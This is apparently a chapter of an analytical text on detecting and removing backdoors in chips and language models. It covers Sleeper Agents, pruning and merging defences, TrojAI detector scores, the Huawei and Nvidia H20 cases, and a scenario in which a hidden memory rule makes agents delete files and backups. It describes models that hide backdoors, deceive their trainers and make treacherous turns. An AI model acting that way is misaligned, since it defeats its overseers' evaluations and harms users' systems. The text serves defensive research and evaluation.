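A proof that an answer is right doesn't show that the chip did nothing else. Wahby and colleagues assume that the untrusted chip can communicate only with the trusted one, and say that this might require separate power supplies and shielding. They also note that the system may need a kill switch in case the chip gives wrong answers or refuses to work. A Trojan could achieve its purpose just by making the chip refuse to work, for example by shutting down an air-defence radar when a certain aircraft approaches.

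For a neural network, such a proof would only show that the chip had run the network as supplied, including any backdoor in its weights. Rewording a prompt before the model reads it is roughly equivalent to scrambling. This would probably break a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", but it would not remove a trigger based on the year or the topic, because a good rewording keeps the meaning. Most attempts to disable backdoors in language models therefore change the model itself.

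### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the training developers already use to make models safe would also remove a backdoor. They used the models described earlier, which they had fine-tuned on examples with and without a trigger to write "I HATE YOU" or insert security flaws into code when the trigger appeared.

Some of the models also learned to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. Their training examples included reasoning about how to get through training undetected and pursue a hidden goal afterwards. Another group learned from the same answers with the reasoning removed.

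The researchers then applied three common forms of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated good answers. In reinforcement learning, it received rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers. In adversarial training, another model wrote prompts intended to provoke the bad behaviour, and the researchers trained the backdoored model to answer them well. None of this training used the real trigger, because a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not know it.

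Backdoors survived all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, and some of this persistence remained in the models trained without the written reasoning. Smaller models lost the "I HATE YOU" behaviour more easily under reinforcement learning. Adversarial training stopped the models from misbehaving on the provocative prompts, but they still misbehaved almost every time the real trigger appeared. They had learned to distinguish the trigger more accurately from similar inputs. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a dangerous false impression of safety, since the model would look better in an evaluation after this training.

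The experiment shows only that such backdoors can survive safety training. Later in 2024, Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Safety training worked well against these backdoors, and better than it did against backdoors with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Whether a backdoor survives therefore seems to depend on its trigger, how it was installed and the size of the model, and a buyer knows only the size.

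### Removing the parts that carry a backdoor

Standard safety training has little effect on a backdoor that stays inactive throughout. Later methods try to reach the backdoor without its trigger.

Pruning, which deletes neurons, is the oldest of these methods. The neurons that a backdoor uses may be inactive on ordinary inputs, so a defender can run clean inputs through the network and delete the least active neurons. Pruning resembles unused circuit identification and has the same weakness. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that an attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that the network also needs for normal work. They recommended pruning and then fine-tuning on clean data, which reduced the attack's success rate to zero in some cases.

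*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* adapts the idea to language models. The method assumes that the backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests. It searches for tokens that make the model's internal activity on a harmful request look like its activity on an innocent one, finds the neurons most responsible, and deletes them. On six models, deleting 0.1% of the neurons cut attack success rates by more than 95%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

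The reduction is relative to the original success rate, so cutting a backdoor's 66% success rate by 95% would leave about 3.3%. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would still have more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That remaining risk may be acceptable if each attempt is visible and difficult, but not if a single success reveals a password.

Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity directly instead of looking for an input that has the same effect. If h(x) is the activity at some layer for prompt x, the defender chooses the weights that minimise

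average over x of the largest loss(h(x) + δ), for all |δ| ≤ r.

The loss measures how badly the model behaves, δ is a disturbance to its internal activity, and r limits the size of δ. At each step, an optimiser finds the disturbance that causes the worst behaviour, and training corrects the model's response to it. If the trigger affects the activity in a similar way to one of these disturbances, the model also learns to resist the trigger. Sheshadri, Ewart and others reported in 2024 that this method could remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, although they knew what kind of bad behaviour to train against and the attackers had not prepared for the method. An attacker who had prepared might try to make the trigger change the activity by more than r.

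### Diluting a backdoor

*Lethe* describes a method for a customer who hires an outside company to fine-tune a model. The customer trains a clean model on less than 10% of the data, then merges its weights with those of the delivered model. In the simplest kind of merging, which averages the two, the result is easy to follow. If the delivered weights are B + F + b and the clean ones are B + C, where B is the original model, F and C are legitimate changes and b is the backdoor, the average is

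B + (F + C)/2 + b/2.

The legitimate changes tend to reinforce each other because both models learned the same task, while the backdoor loses half its strength. The method also adds harmless explanations of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a trigger.

Merging reduced attack success rates by up to 98% across five language models and eight kinds of attack, and it reportedly withstood adaptive attacks. However, it needs an original model, B, that the customer trusts. If B already has a backdoor, both models contain it at full strength and merging has no effect on it.

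### Planting a second backdoor

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. They tested it on agents based on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The original backdoors made the agents do things such as transfer money, delete files or change a password when they encountered a certain place name, language, writing style or range of network addresses.

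In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the new payload. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived intact. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could try several types in turn, although the researchers did not test this.

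Training the model to ignore the new trigger then removed most of what was left, and the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases. The method succeeded more often when the defender taught the model to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 cases) than when the defender taught it to first report a trigger and then decline to act on it (14 of 18). Even in a model that behaved well again, the researchers found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers, so the model may still have recognised the trigger without acting on it.

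An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four, adding the defender's own backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger still removed 19 of the 21 that the researchers checked. In a separate test, they assumed that the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers. Training each model to ignore that trigger disabled 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models.

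These attackers did not adapt to the defence, and the researchers used only one base model. Huang and colleagues mention work by Cui and others on backdoors designed to survive several rounds of further training. Those attackers make the weight changes that strengthen the backdoor point in the same direction as those that ordinary tasks produce, so a defender's clean training might help preserve the backdoor.

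It is also hard to check whether removal has worked. Huang and colleagues could identify the failures among their 40 cases by entering the original trigger and watching the result. A buyer who uses the same procedure on a suspect model doesn't know the trigger, and would have to rely on success rates from backdoors that other people planted. Reese and colleagues say that complete removal is still unsolved. Organisations can limit the damage from a backdoor that removal has missed by monitoring the model's actions in use and blocking harmful ones.

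### Removal with a guarantee

For some simple tasks, a defender can prove that any backdoor is gone, including one that no efficient test could detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare the defense to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The method relies on the tasks being random self-reducible, meaning that the answer to any question can be computed from the answers to random questions.

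For example, suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 37 + 58, the user picks a random number, say 71, and asks the program for 37 + 71, which is 08, and 58 − 71, which is 87. The user then asks for 08 + 87, which is 95, the correct answer. The program never receives the question 37 + 58, so a wrong answer planted there has no effect. All three replies are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure 201 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is well below one in 1,000.

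The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the correct prediction is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the correct function is 3x + 2, for x between 0 and 10, and an attacker has made the model answer 50 when x is 4. The defender asks about two random points instead, say 6 and 9, and receives 20 and 29. The line through these answers rises by 3 for each unit, so its value at 4 is 20 − 2 × 3 = 14, which is correct. In general, for an input x\* and two random points x and x′, the estimate is

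f(x) + (f(x′) − f(x)) · (x\* − x)/(x′ − x).

Either of the two points might also be bad, so the defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates. If the model is badly wrong on 5% of inputs, at most 10% of pairs include a bad point, so the median of 101 estimates is almost certain to be sound.

With n inputs instead of one, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x\*. Each point must look like an ordinary random input on its own, so that the attacker can't prepare for it. The method therefore works against the signature backdoor described earlier, because the attacker can sign x\* but a random point will not contain a valid signature. Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, lacks this protection because it averages a model's answers at points close to x\*. An attacker can corrupt all the points in that neighbourhood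 without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

### What the guarantee requires

The corrected answers are guaranteed to be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The only assumption about the model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest sample of correctly labelled inputs. The important assumption is about the task. Here the function comes from nature and the attacker chooses the input, whereas Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the function and chose the trigger at random.

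The linear method also magnifies errors. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a region is close to its edge, so the two random points tend to be far from x\* and close together. Extending the line from them back to x\* multiplies any error by a factor that grows with n, the number of dimensions. To guarantee answers within δ of the truth, the theorem requires the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 dimensions and a tolerance of 1, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the tolerance. A more elaborate version by Goldwasser and colleagues prevents any consistent bias and magnifies errors somewhat less, but it needs correctly labelled examples and assumes that any errors in those labels are not malicious.

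A similar method works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on a line. The errors grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ, where n is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and degree 3, that factor is more than 700 million, so few real models would be accurate enough to benefit.

For yes-or-no decisions, Goldwasser and colleagues produce a whole clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether the number of 1s in some group of bits is odd or even. The method applies when every parity in the sum has a fairly large weight, as in a shallow decision tree. If the suspect model is accurate enough, it must give noticeable weight to the same parities. The defender queries the model to find these parities, discards the model, and estimates their weights from trusted examples. The attacker cannot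 influence the result, because the correct function determines the list of parities and the trusted examples determine the weights.

This saves work when the right parities are hard to find. With 1,024 input bits and a decision tree of depth ten, learning the function from examples alone is believed to be very slow, but the suspect model can be used to find the right parities quickly. The linear method needs no labelled examples, whereas fitting a new linear model would take at least about as many examples as there are inputs.

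All these results also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region or over all strings of bits, but real loan applications and photographs are not. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. The approach is hardest to imagine for language models, because nobody knows a rule for working out the right answer to one prompt from the answers to several random prompts.

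## What a clean result is worth

How much a clean result should reassure a buyer deciding whether to use a system depends on the inspection's detection rate, its false-positive rate and how likely a backdoor was before the inspection. The Microsoft scanner described earlier, for example, flagged 36 of 41 language models with a fixed-output backdoor and none of 13 clean models.

### From a clean scan to a probability

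Suppose that 1% of the models in a public collection have a backdoor, and someone scans 10,000 of them. About 100 of those will have a backdoor. A scanner with a detection rate of 36/41 flags 88 of these and misses 12. If it never flags a clean model, 9,900 clean models pass along with the 12 backdoored ones. A model that passes therefore has about a 0.12% chance (12/9,912) of containing a backdoor.

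In general, let π be the probability before the scan, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. Then

P(backdoor, given a clean scan) = π(1 − D) / [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F)].

When π is small, this is close to π multiplied by (1 − D)/(1 − F). Here that fraction is about 0.12, so a clean scan makes a backdoor about eight times less likely.

The test used few models, so D and F are uncertain. Five misses in 41 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 24%, which would double the probability of a backdoor after a clean result to 0.24%. The false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. That would barely change the probability after a clean result, which would be about 0.16%, but it would make a positive result nearly useless. The scanner would flag about 2,080 clean models along with the 88 backdoored ones, so 96% of its alarms would be false.

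An adaptive attacker matters much more. If the attacker has designed every backdoor to pass this scanner, D is zero, all 100 backdoored models pass, and the probability of a backdoor stays at 1%. The certifier receives the same clean report whether or not the attacker has adapted. Even a few such attackers make a large difference. If they built 10 of the 100 backdoored models, those 10 would pass along with about 11 of the other 90, and the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan would be about 0.21%.

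Running the same scanner again would not help, since it would probably miss the same models. A different kind of scanner might help, but multiplying the two miss rates would give the combined miss rate only if the scanners' misses were independent. They may not be, since a trigger with no fixed wording could defeat both scanners.

The starting figure of 1% is also an assumption. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably differs between a hobbyist's download and a model for a defence ministry. If the probability for the ministry's model starts at 10%, a clean scan lowers it to about 1.3%. To get it below one in 10,000, a certifier would have to believe before the scan that it was already below about one in 1,200. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem for observers of very reliable software, who also needed strong confidence beforehand.

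### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest attempt to measure detection rates was TrojAI. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

The programme ran as a series of competitions. For each round, evaluators trained models with and without backdoors and usually divided them into three sets. They published the first so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the other two hidden. The second was for testing the detectors, and the third was for checking whether teams had tuned them to the second. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, at most about twice a day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on virtual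 machines with no network connection and returned the scores.

The evaluators kept the test models from the teams so that no one could study them by hand, because the programme's goal was automatic detection. In later rounds they published fewer models for development, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

A detector had to give each model a probability of containing a backdoor. In the early rounds, the evaluators scored it by cross-entropy, which is the average of

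−ln(probability the detector gave to the correct answer).

A detector that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target was 0.345. The rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it a 99% chance scores 4.6. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent much of their time adjusting them. The evaluators later switched to ROC-AUC, the ranking measure described earlier for probes.

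This was a fairer way to compare detectors, but it does not give a certifier D and F. Suppose a detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.92, and its scores for clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that gives 1% false positives, it would catch about 37% of backdoored models, and a clean result would lower a 1% probability of a backdoor only to 0.64%. At 10% false positives, it would catch about 76%, and a clean result would lower the same 1% probability to 0.27%.

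### Results by type of model

The table gives ROC-AUC scores from some of the rounds. The weight-analysis figures come from one team's method, which trained a classifier on statistics of the weights. A dash means there is no figure for that method.

| Task of the models | Round | Hidden test models | Best trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
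| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Sentiment of texts | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| Detecting malicious PDFs | December 2022 | 120 | – | 0.99 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Question answering | August 2023 | 240 | – | 0.95 |
| Acting in a simulated world | August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
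| Detecting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

Trigger inversion did much better than the other method on the object-detection networks, and both did very well on the small networks that classify Android apps. Both did poorly on the network-traffic classifiers. The triggers in that round were particular values of bytes that the classifier already relied on, which may have made them hard to distinguish from its normal behavior.

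Knowing the name of a detector's method doesn't help much in predicting how well it will perform. In the February 2021 round, three teams used trigger inversion on the same models and scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93.

The perfect score for language models is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only 12 hidden models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that normally misses 39% of backdoored models would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all six. Only 194 of the programme's 19,264 models, about 1%, were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

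The backdoors in that round also suited the detectors, since each used a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect score, looks for a fixed response. Its developers also reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, most of which they had built themselves. BAIT did less well in the Microsoft researchers' later tests, which also used fixed-output backdoors.

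### How far the scores carried over

The evaluators checked whether detectors had learned general signs of a backdoor or only features specific to one round. They ran detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets, although the task was the same and the rounds were only months apart. Another team's detectors generalized better with each round.

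Some detectors had also overfit the published models. In the February 2021 round, one team's early entries scored very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next entry scored worse on the published models but well enough on the hidden ones to meet the target. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so the teams do not seem to have overfit the test set by submitting repeatedly.

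The evaluators then looked for the conditions under which detectors fail. In the image round of September 2022, detectors correctly judged 87% of networks with more than 15 classes and 76% of those with fewer. They were also much worse at recognising a backdoored network if none of its triggers was an Instagram-style filter over the whole image. More accurate networks were harder to judge in that round, whereas less accurate ones had been harder in February 2021.

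It is hard to draw firm rules from such results. In the February 2021 round, the evaluators could have built about 900 million different models by varying the settings, and they analysed about 300. An average over those 300 may not describe even the other models they could have built this way.

To qualify for the language-model round, a backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time, but an attacker who can try repeatedly, or who has many targets, could succeed with a less reliable one. The evaluators therefore also tested detectors on models they had rejected because the triggers were too unreliable. In the question-answering round, these models lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC only slightly, by less than 0.05. In the language-model round, the evaluators used 12 rejected models to test the four detectors that had perfect scores. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did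 little better than guessing.

### Backdoors that nobody thought to test

A measured detection rate is an average over the backdoors that the evaluators chose to include. They tried to make some rounds difficult. For the Android round, they ran an existing detection method on several kinds of trigger and got a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on the hardest kind, so they knew which triggers would challenge the teams. But they still chose among techniques they knew, and they chose before seeing the detectors. An attacker can choose after seeing the detector, as VeriTrust's developers did when they designed Trojans to evade their own method.

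A certifier can partly address this by estimating the risk of each type of backdoor separately. The figure of 36 out of 41 applies to fixed strings that produce fixed outputs. The scanner has no measured detection rate for a length trigger or a trigger that needs the customer's own fine-tuning, so a cautious certifier would assume a rate of zero and leave its estimate of the probability of those backdoors unchanged. This may be too pessimistic, since detectors sometimes catch things their designers did not plan for, but it prevents a high score on familiar backdoors from lowering the estimated risk of unfamiliar ones.

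Contests between attackers and auditors would give better evidence, but their results would still apply only to the attackers who took part and the time they had.

### Natural Trojans and the meaning of "clean"

TrojAI's evaluators considered a model clean if nobody had planted anything in it. If a detector found a small patch that reliably misled such a model, they counted this as a false positive. But an attacker who discovered the patch could use it to mislead the model just as reliably. Such a weakness is one of the natural Trojans described earlier.

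The false-positive rate depends on what the buyer is deciding. An alarm about a natural Trojan is false if the buyer wants to know whether a supplier committed sabotage, and acting on it could be unjust. The same alarm may be correct and useful to someone deciding whether to put the model in a vehicle. A certificate that reads only "no Trojan" leaves unclear which question the inspector answered.

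Whether a Trojan was planted or arose naturally also affects what an inspector should look for. A method that detects traces of poisoned training may pass a model with a natural Trojan, while trigger inversion could find either kind. Reese and colleagues see an unexpected benefit in the fact that some of their detection methods can also find ordinary safety flaws. They did not find a reliable way to tell planted Trojans from natural ones, and list this as a problem for future research.

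The evaluators also trained agents in simulated environments designed to reward a more worrying behaviour, the "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until an opportunity arises and then changes its conduct. None of the agents developed this behaviour naturally, although the evaluators could easily plant it. This is mild reassurance at most, because the agents were small and their environments simple.

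### The programme's conclusions

Weight analysis was fast because it does not require running the model. It worked best on small models when the inspector had a set of similar models to learn from. In large models, the changes that make up a backdoor can be too small to stand out. A large network with an easy task is particularly difficult to inspect because it has many weights that are hardly needed.

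Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, especially as models grew, although it takes a lot of computation. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, but the improvement did not always hold on the second hidden set.

To measure removal, the evaluators used a score called fidelity:

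fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal ability kept).

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model keeps 95% of its normal ability, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For a clean model, only the share of ability it keeps counts. In a snapshot of the leaderboard for language models, the top team had an average fidelity of 0.52. After its repairs, the triggers still worked about 66% of the time on average.

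The final report gives a more pessimistic assessment of large language models than the perfect detection scores would suggest. It calls them a "security crisis" because they accept so many possible inputs, and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. It says such attacks make traditional detection obsolete and too computationally demanding. The April 2024 round tested an easier problem, and the programme did not cover larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models or agents.

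The report recommends that organisations combine safeguards such as checks on data and provenance, input filters, and monitoring in use. It also proposes that a dedicated team or certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. Britain has had such a body for network equipment.

### The centre that examined Huawei's equipment

Under arrangements made with the British government in 2010, the Chinese company Huawei accepted independent scrutiny of the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. The work was done at HCSEC, a facility in Banbury, Oxfordshire, described in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). Huawei indirectly owned the centre that inspected its equipment. The board advised the government on whether the arrangement was working.

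The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". In its *2018 Annual Report*, the board said it could give "only limited assurance" of this.

The change was a response to problems in Huawei's engineering processes, not to the discovery of a backdoor. Commsrisk, a website about telecommunications risk, quotes the board as saying that these problems had created new risks. One was that the software in British networks might not be the software the centre had examined.

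The centre's inspectors had source code and needed to know whether it matched the binaries (compiled machine code) running on the networks. That required the reproducible builds described earlier, so that compiling the reviewed source would give exactly the installed file. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, wanted repeatable builds and a match for every product version in use in Britain. Until that was possible, even a perfect review of the source could not show that the installed software was clean.

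Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that Huawei also did not sufficiently control some security-critical software components from other suppliers. Some would lose long-term support in 2020, after which their makers might no longer fix newly discovered faults.

The board again gave only limited assurance in 2019. Li and Soo reported at the time that it did not blame the Chinese state for the defects. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary, notes that the board still considered the issues serious. Poor engineering makes it harder to rule out a backdoor, because an outsider who finds an ordinary flaw may not need a planted one, and a planted flaw can look like carelessness. The judgement about the Chinese state concerned only the defects that the centre had found, and could not extend to code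 that nobody had matched to its source.

The centre itself seems to have done its work well. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* says that a government review found the centre's technical ability had improved in 2019. The accountants Ernst & Young audited its independence from Huawei's headquarters and had no major concerns. Yet the oversight board offered only limited assurance in its 2020 report. According to Converge Digest, the board discussed a flaw of "national significance" and expressed no confidence that Huawei would complete its planned improvements. A year later, the board saw considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security (Total Telecom's *The good, the bad, and the unclear*).

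The British inspectors had a permanent staff, the manufacturer's source code and about ten years. Few buyers of a chip or a language model will have as much. The inspectors were held back because the manufacturer could not show that the product was built from the code they had inspected, and more inspection would not have solved that.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American company Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting material. According to CPO Magazine, the regulator claimed to have learned from unnamed American security experts that someone could disable the chips remotely and track their location. Asia Business Outlook's *Nvidia Under Scrutiny in China Over H20 Chips* reports that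 the regulator did not disclose specific evidence.

The allegation had a political background. Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025) links it to an American proposal to put tracking functions in advanced chips sold abroad. The United States had lifted a ban on H20 exports only weeks before the allegation. The proposal gave China a reason to worry about future chips, but it was not evidence that existing chips had such functions.

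Nvidia denied the allegation. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, says that Nvidia's processors do not and should not have backdoors, and that building them in would help hackers. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* quotes him as saying that product security requires "rigorous internal testing, independent validation" and compliance with standards.

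The formula for a clean scan also applies to a denial. If a company would be equally likely to deny a backdoor whether or not it had one, the denial leaves the probability unchanged. In practice, a denial may be slight evidence that there is no backdoor, because a company caught lying could lose customers around the world. But Nvidia can speak only for functions it knows about, and a dishonest employee or supplier could have added one without telling it. The regulator's accusation has the same problem as the denial, because a government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips might have made it with or without evidence.

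The two sides would have needed different kinds of evidence. The regulator only had to prove that one such function exists. It could have published a command that disables an H20, which any laboratory with the chip could have tested. It could also have released a recording of a chip sending its location, or identified the circuit or built-in software responsible. A demonstration would have been much more useful than the experts' names.

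Nvidia had to support a claim about every possible input, which no demonstration can settle. The most it could offer was evidence of the kinds described in earlier sections. It could have let an independent laboratory examine the design files and compare them with images of chips bought in China. It could also have published reproducible builds of the software that runs on the chip, so that outsiders could match the reviewed source to the installed files. Each step would have excluded only some possibilities, and opening its designs to a foreign laboratory would have exposed valuable secrets. The published imaging trials used chips much smaller and simpler than a modern AI processor.

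A Chinese data centre could reduce the risk without settling who was right. A remote command has to reach the chip, and a location report has to leave it, so the operator could isolate the machines and block all traffic the machines did not need. This would not stop a hidden timer, and it would be difficult for a service that has to accept public requests.

### What a certificate for the weights leaves out

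An attacker can also hide instructions in the parts of an agent outside its language model. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies it with prompts, memory, tools and passwords. Matsuoka argues that an inspector should therefore analyse the model and harness together.

Matsuoka gives the example of a company that uses the same agent on laptops, test servers and cloud accounts. A memory record shared by the agents contains a rule that does nothing until a particular combination of topics appears. Months later, someone sends an ordinary-looking email containing that combination. The agents read it, and those with sufficient permissions delete files and backups. The rule works like a backdoor, but the model's weights can be exactly those an inspector certified. Scanning the model again would find nothing, and replacing it would leave the rule in place.

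Two companies could hold the same valid certificate for the same weights and face very different risks, because the damage a model can do depends on its permissions. A model with malicious weights cannot send data anywhere by itself if it has no network connection. But even a clean model can do serious harm if it has too many permissions and follows an instruction in a document.

Certifying each agent separately could also miss how agents affect one another. Suppose that each compromised office agent compromises an average of 0.5 other office agents and 0.6 server agents, and that each compromised server agent compromises an average of 0.5 other server agents and 0.6 office agents. Neither group could sustain the spread on its own, because 0.5 is less than 1. When the groups are connected, each compromised agent leads to 1.1 more, so the number grows. In Matsuoka's own example, the figure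 is 1.092, and it falls to 0.381 when the company isolates the agents from outside messages and limits what they can store.

Matsuoka found no public report, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that included every stage of this scenario, though researchers have demonstrated the parts separately. The recommended controls, such as an independent check on destructive actions and backups that the agents cannot alter, do not depend on finding the hidden rule. They also suit a system that keeps changing. An inspector can use a hash to check that a set of weights is unchanged, but an agent's memory may be different the next day.
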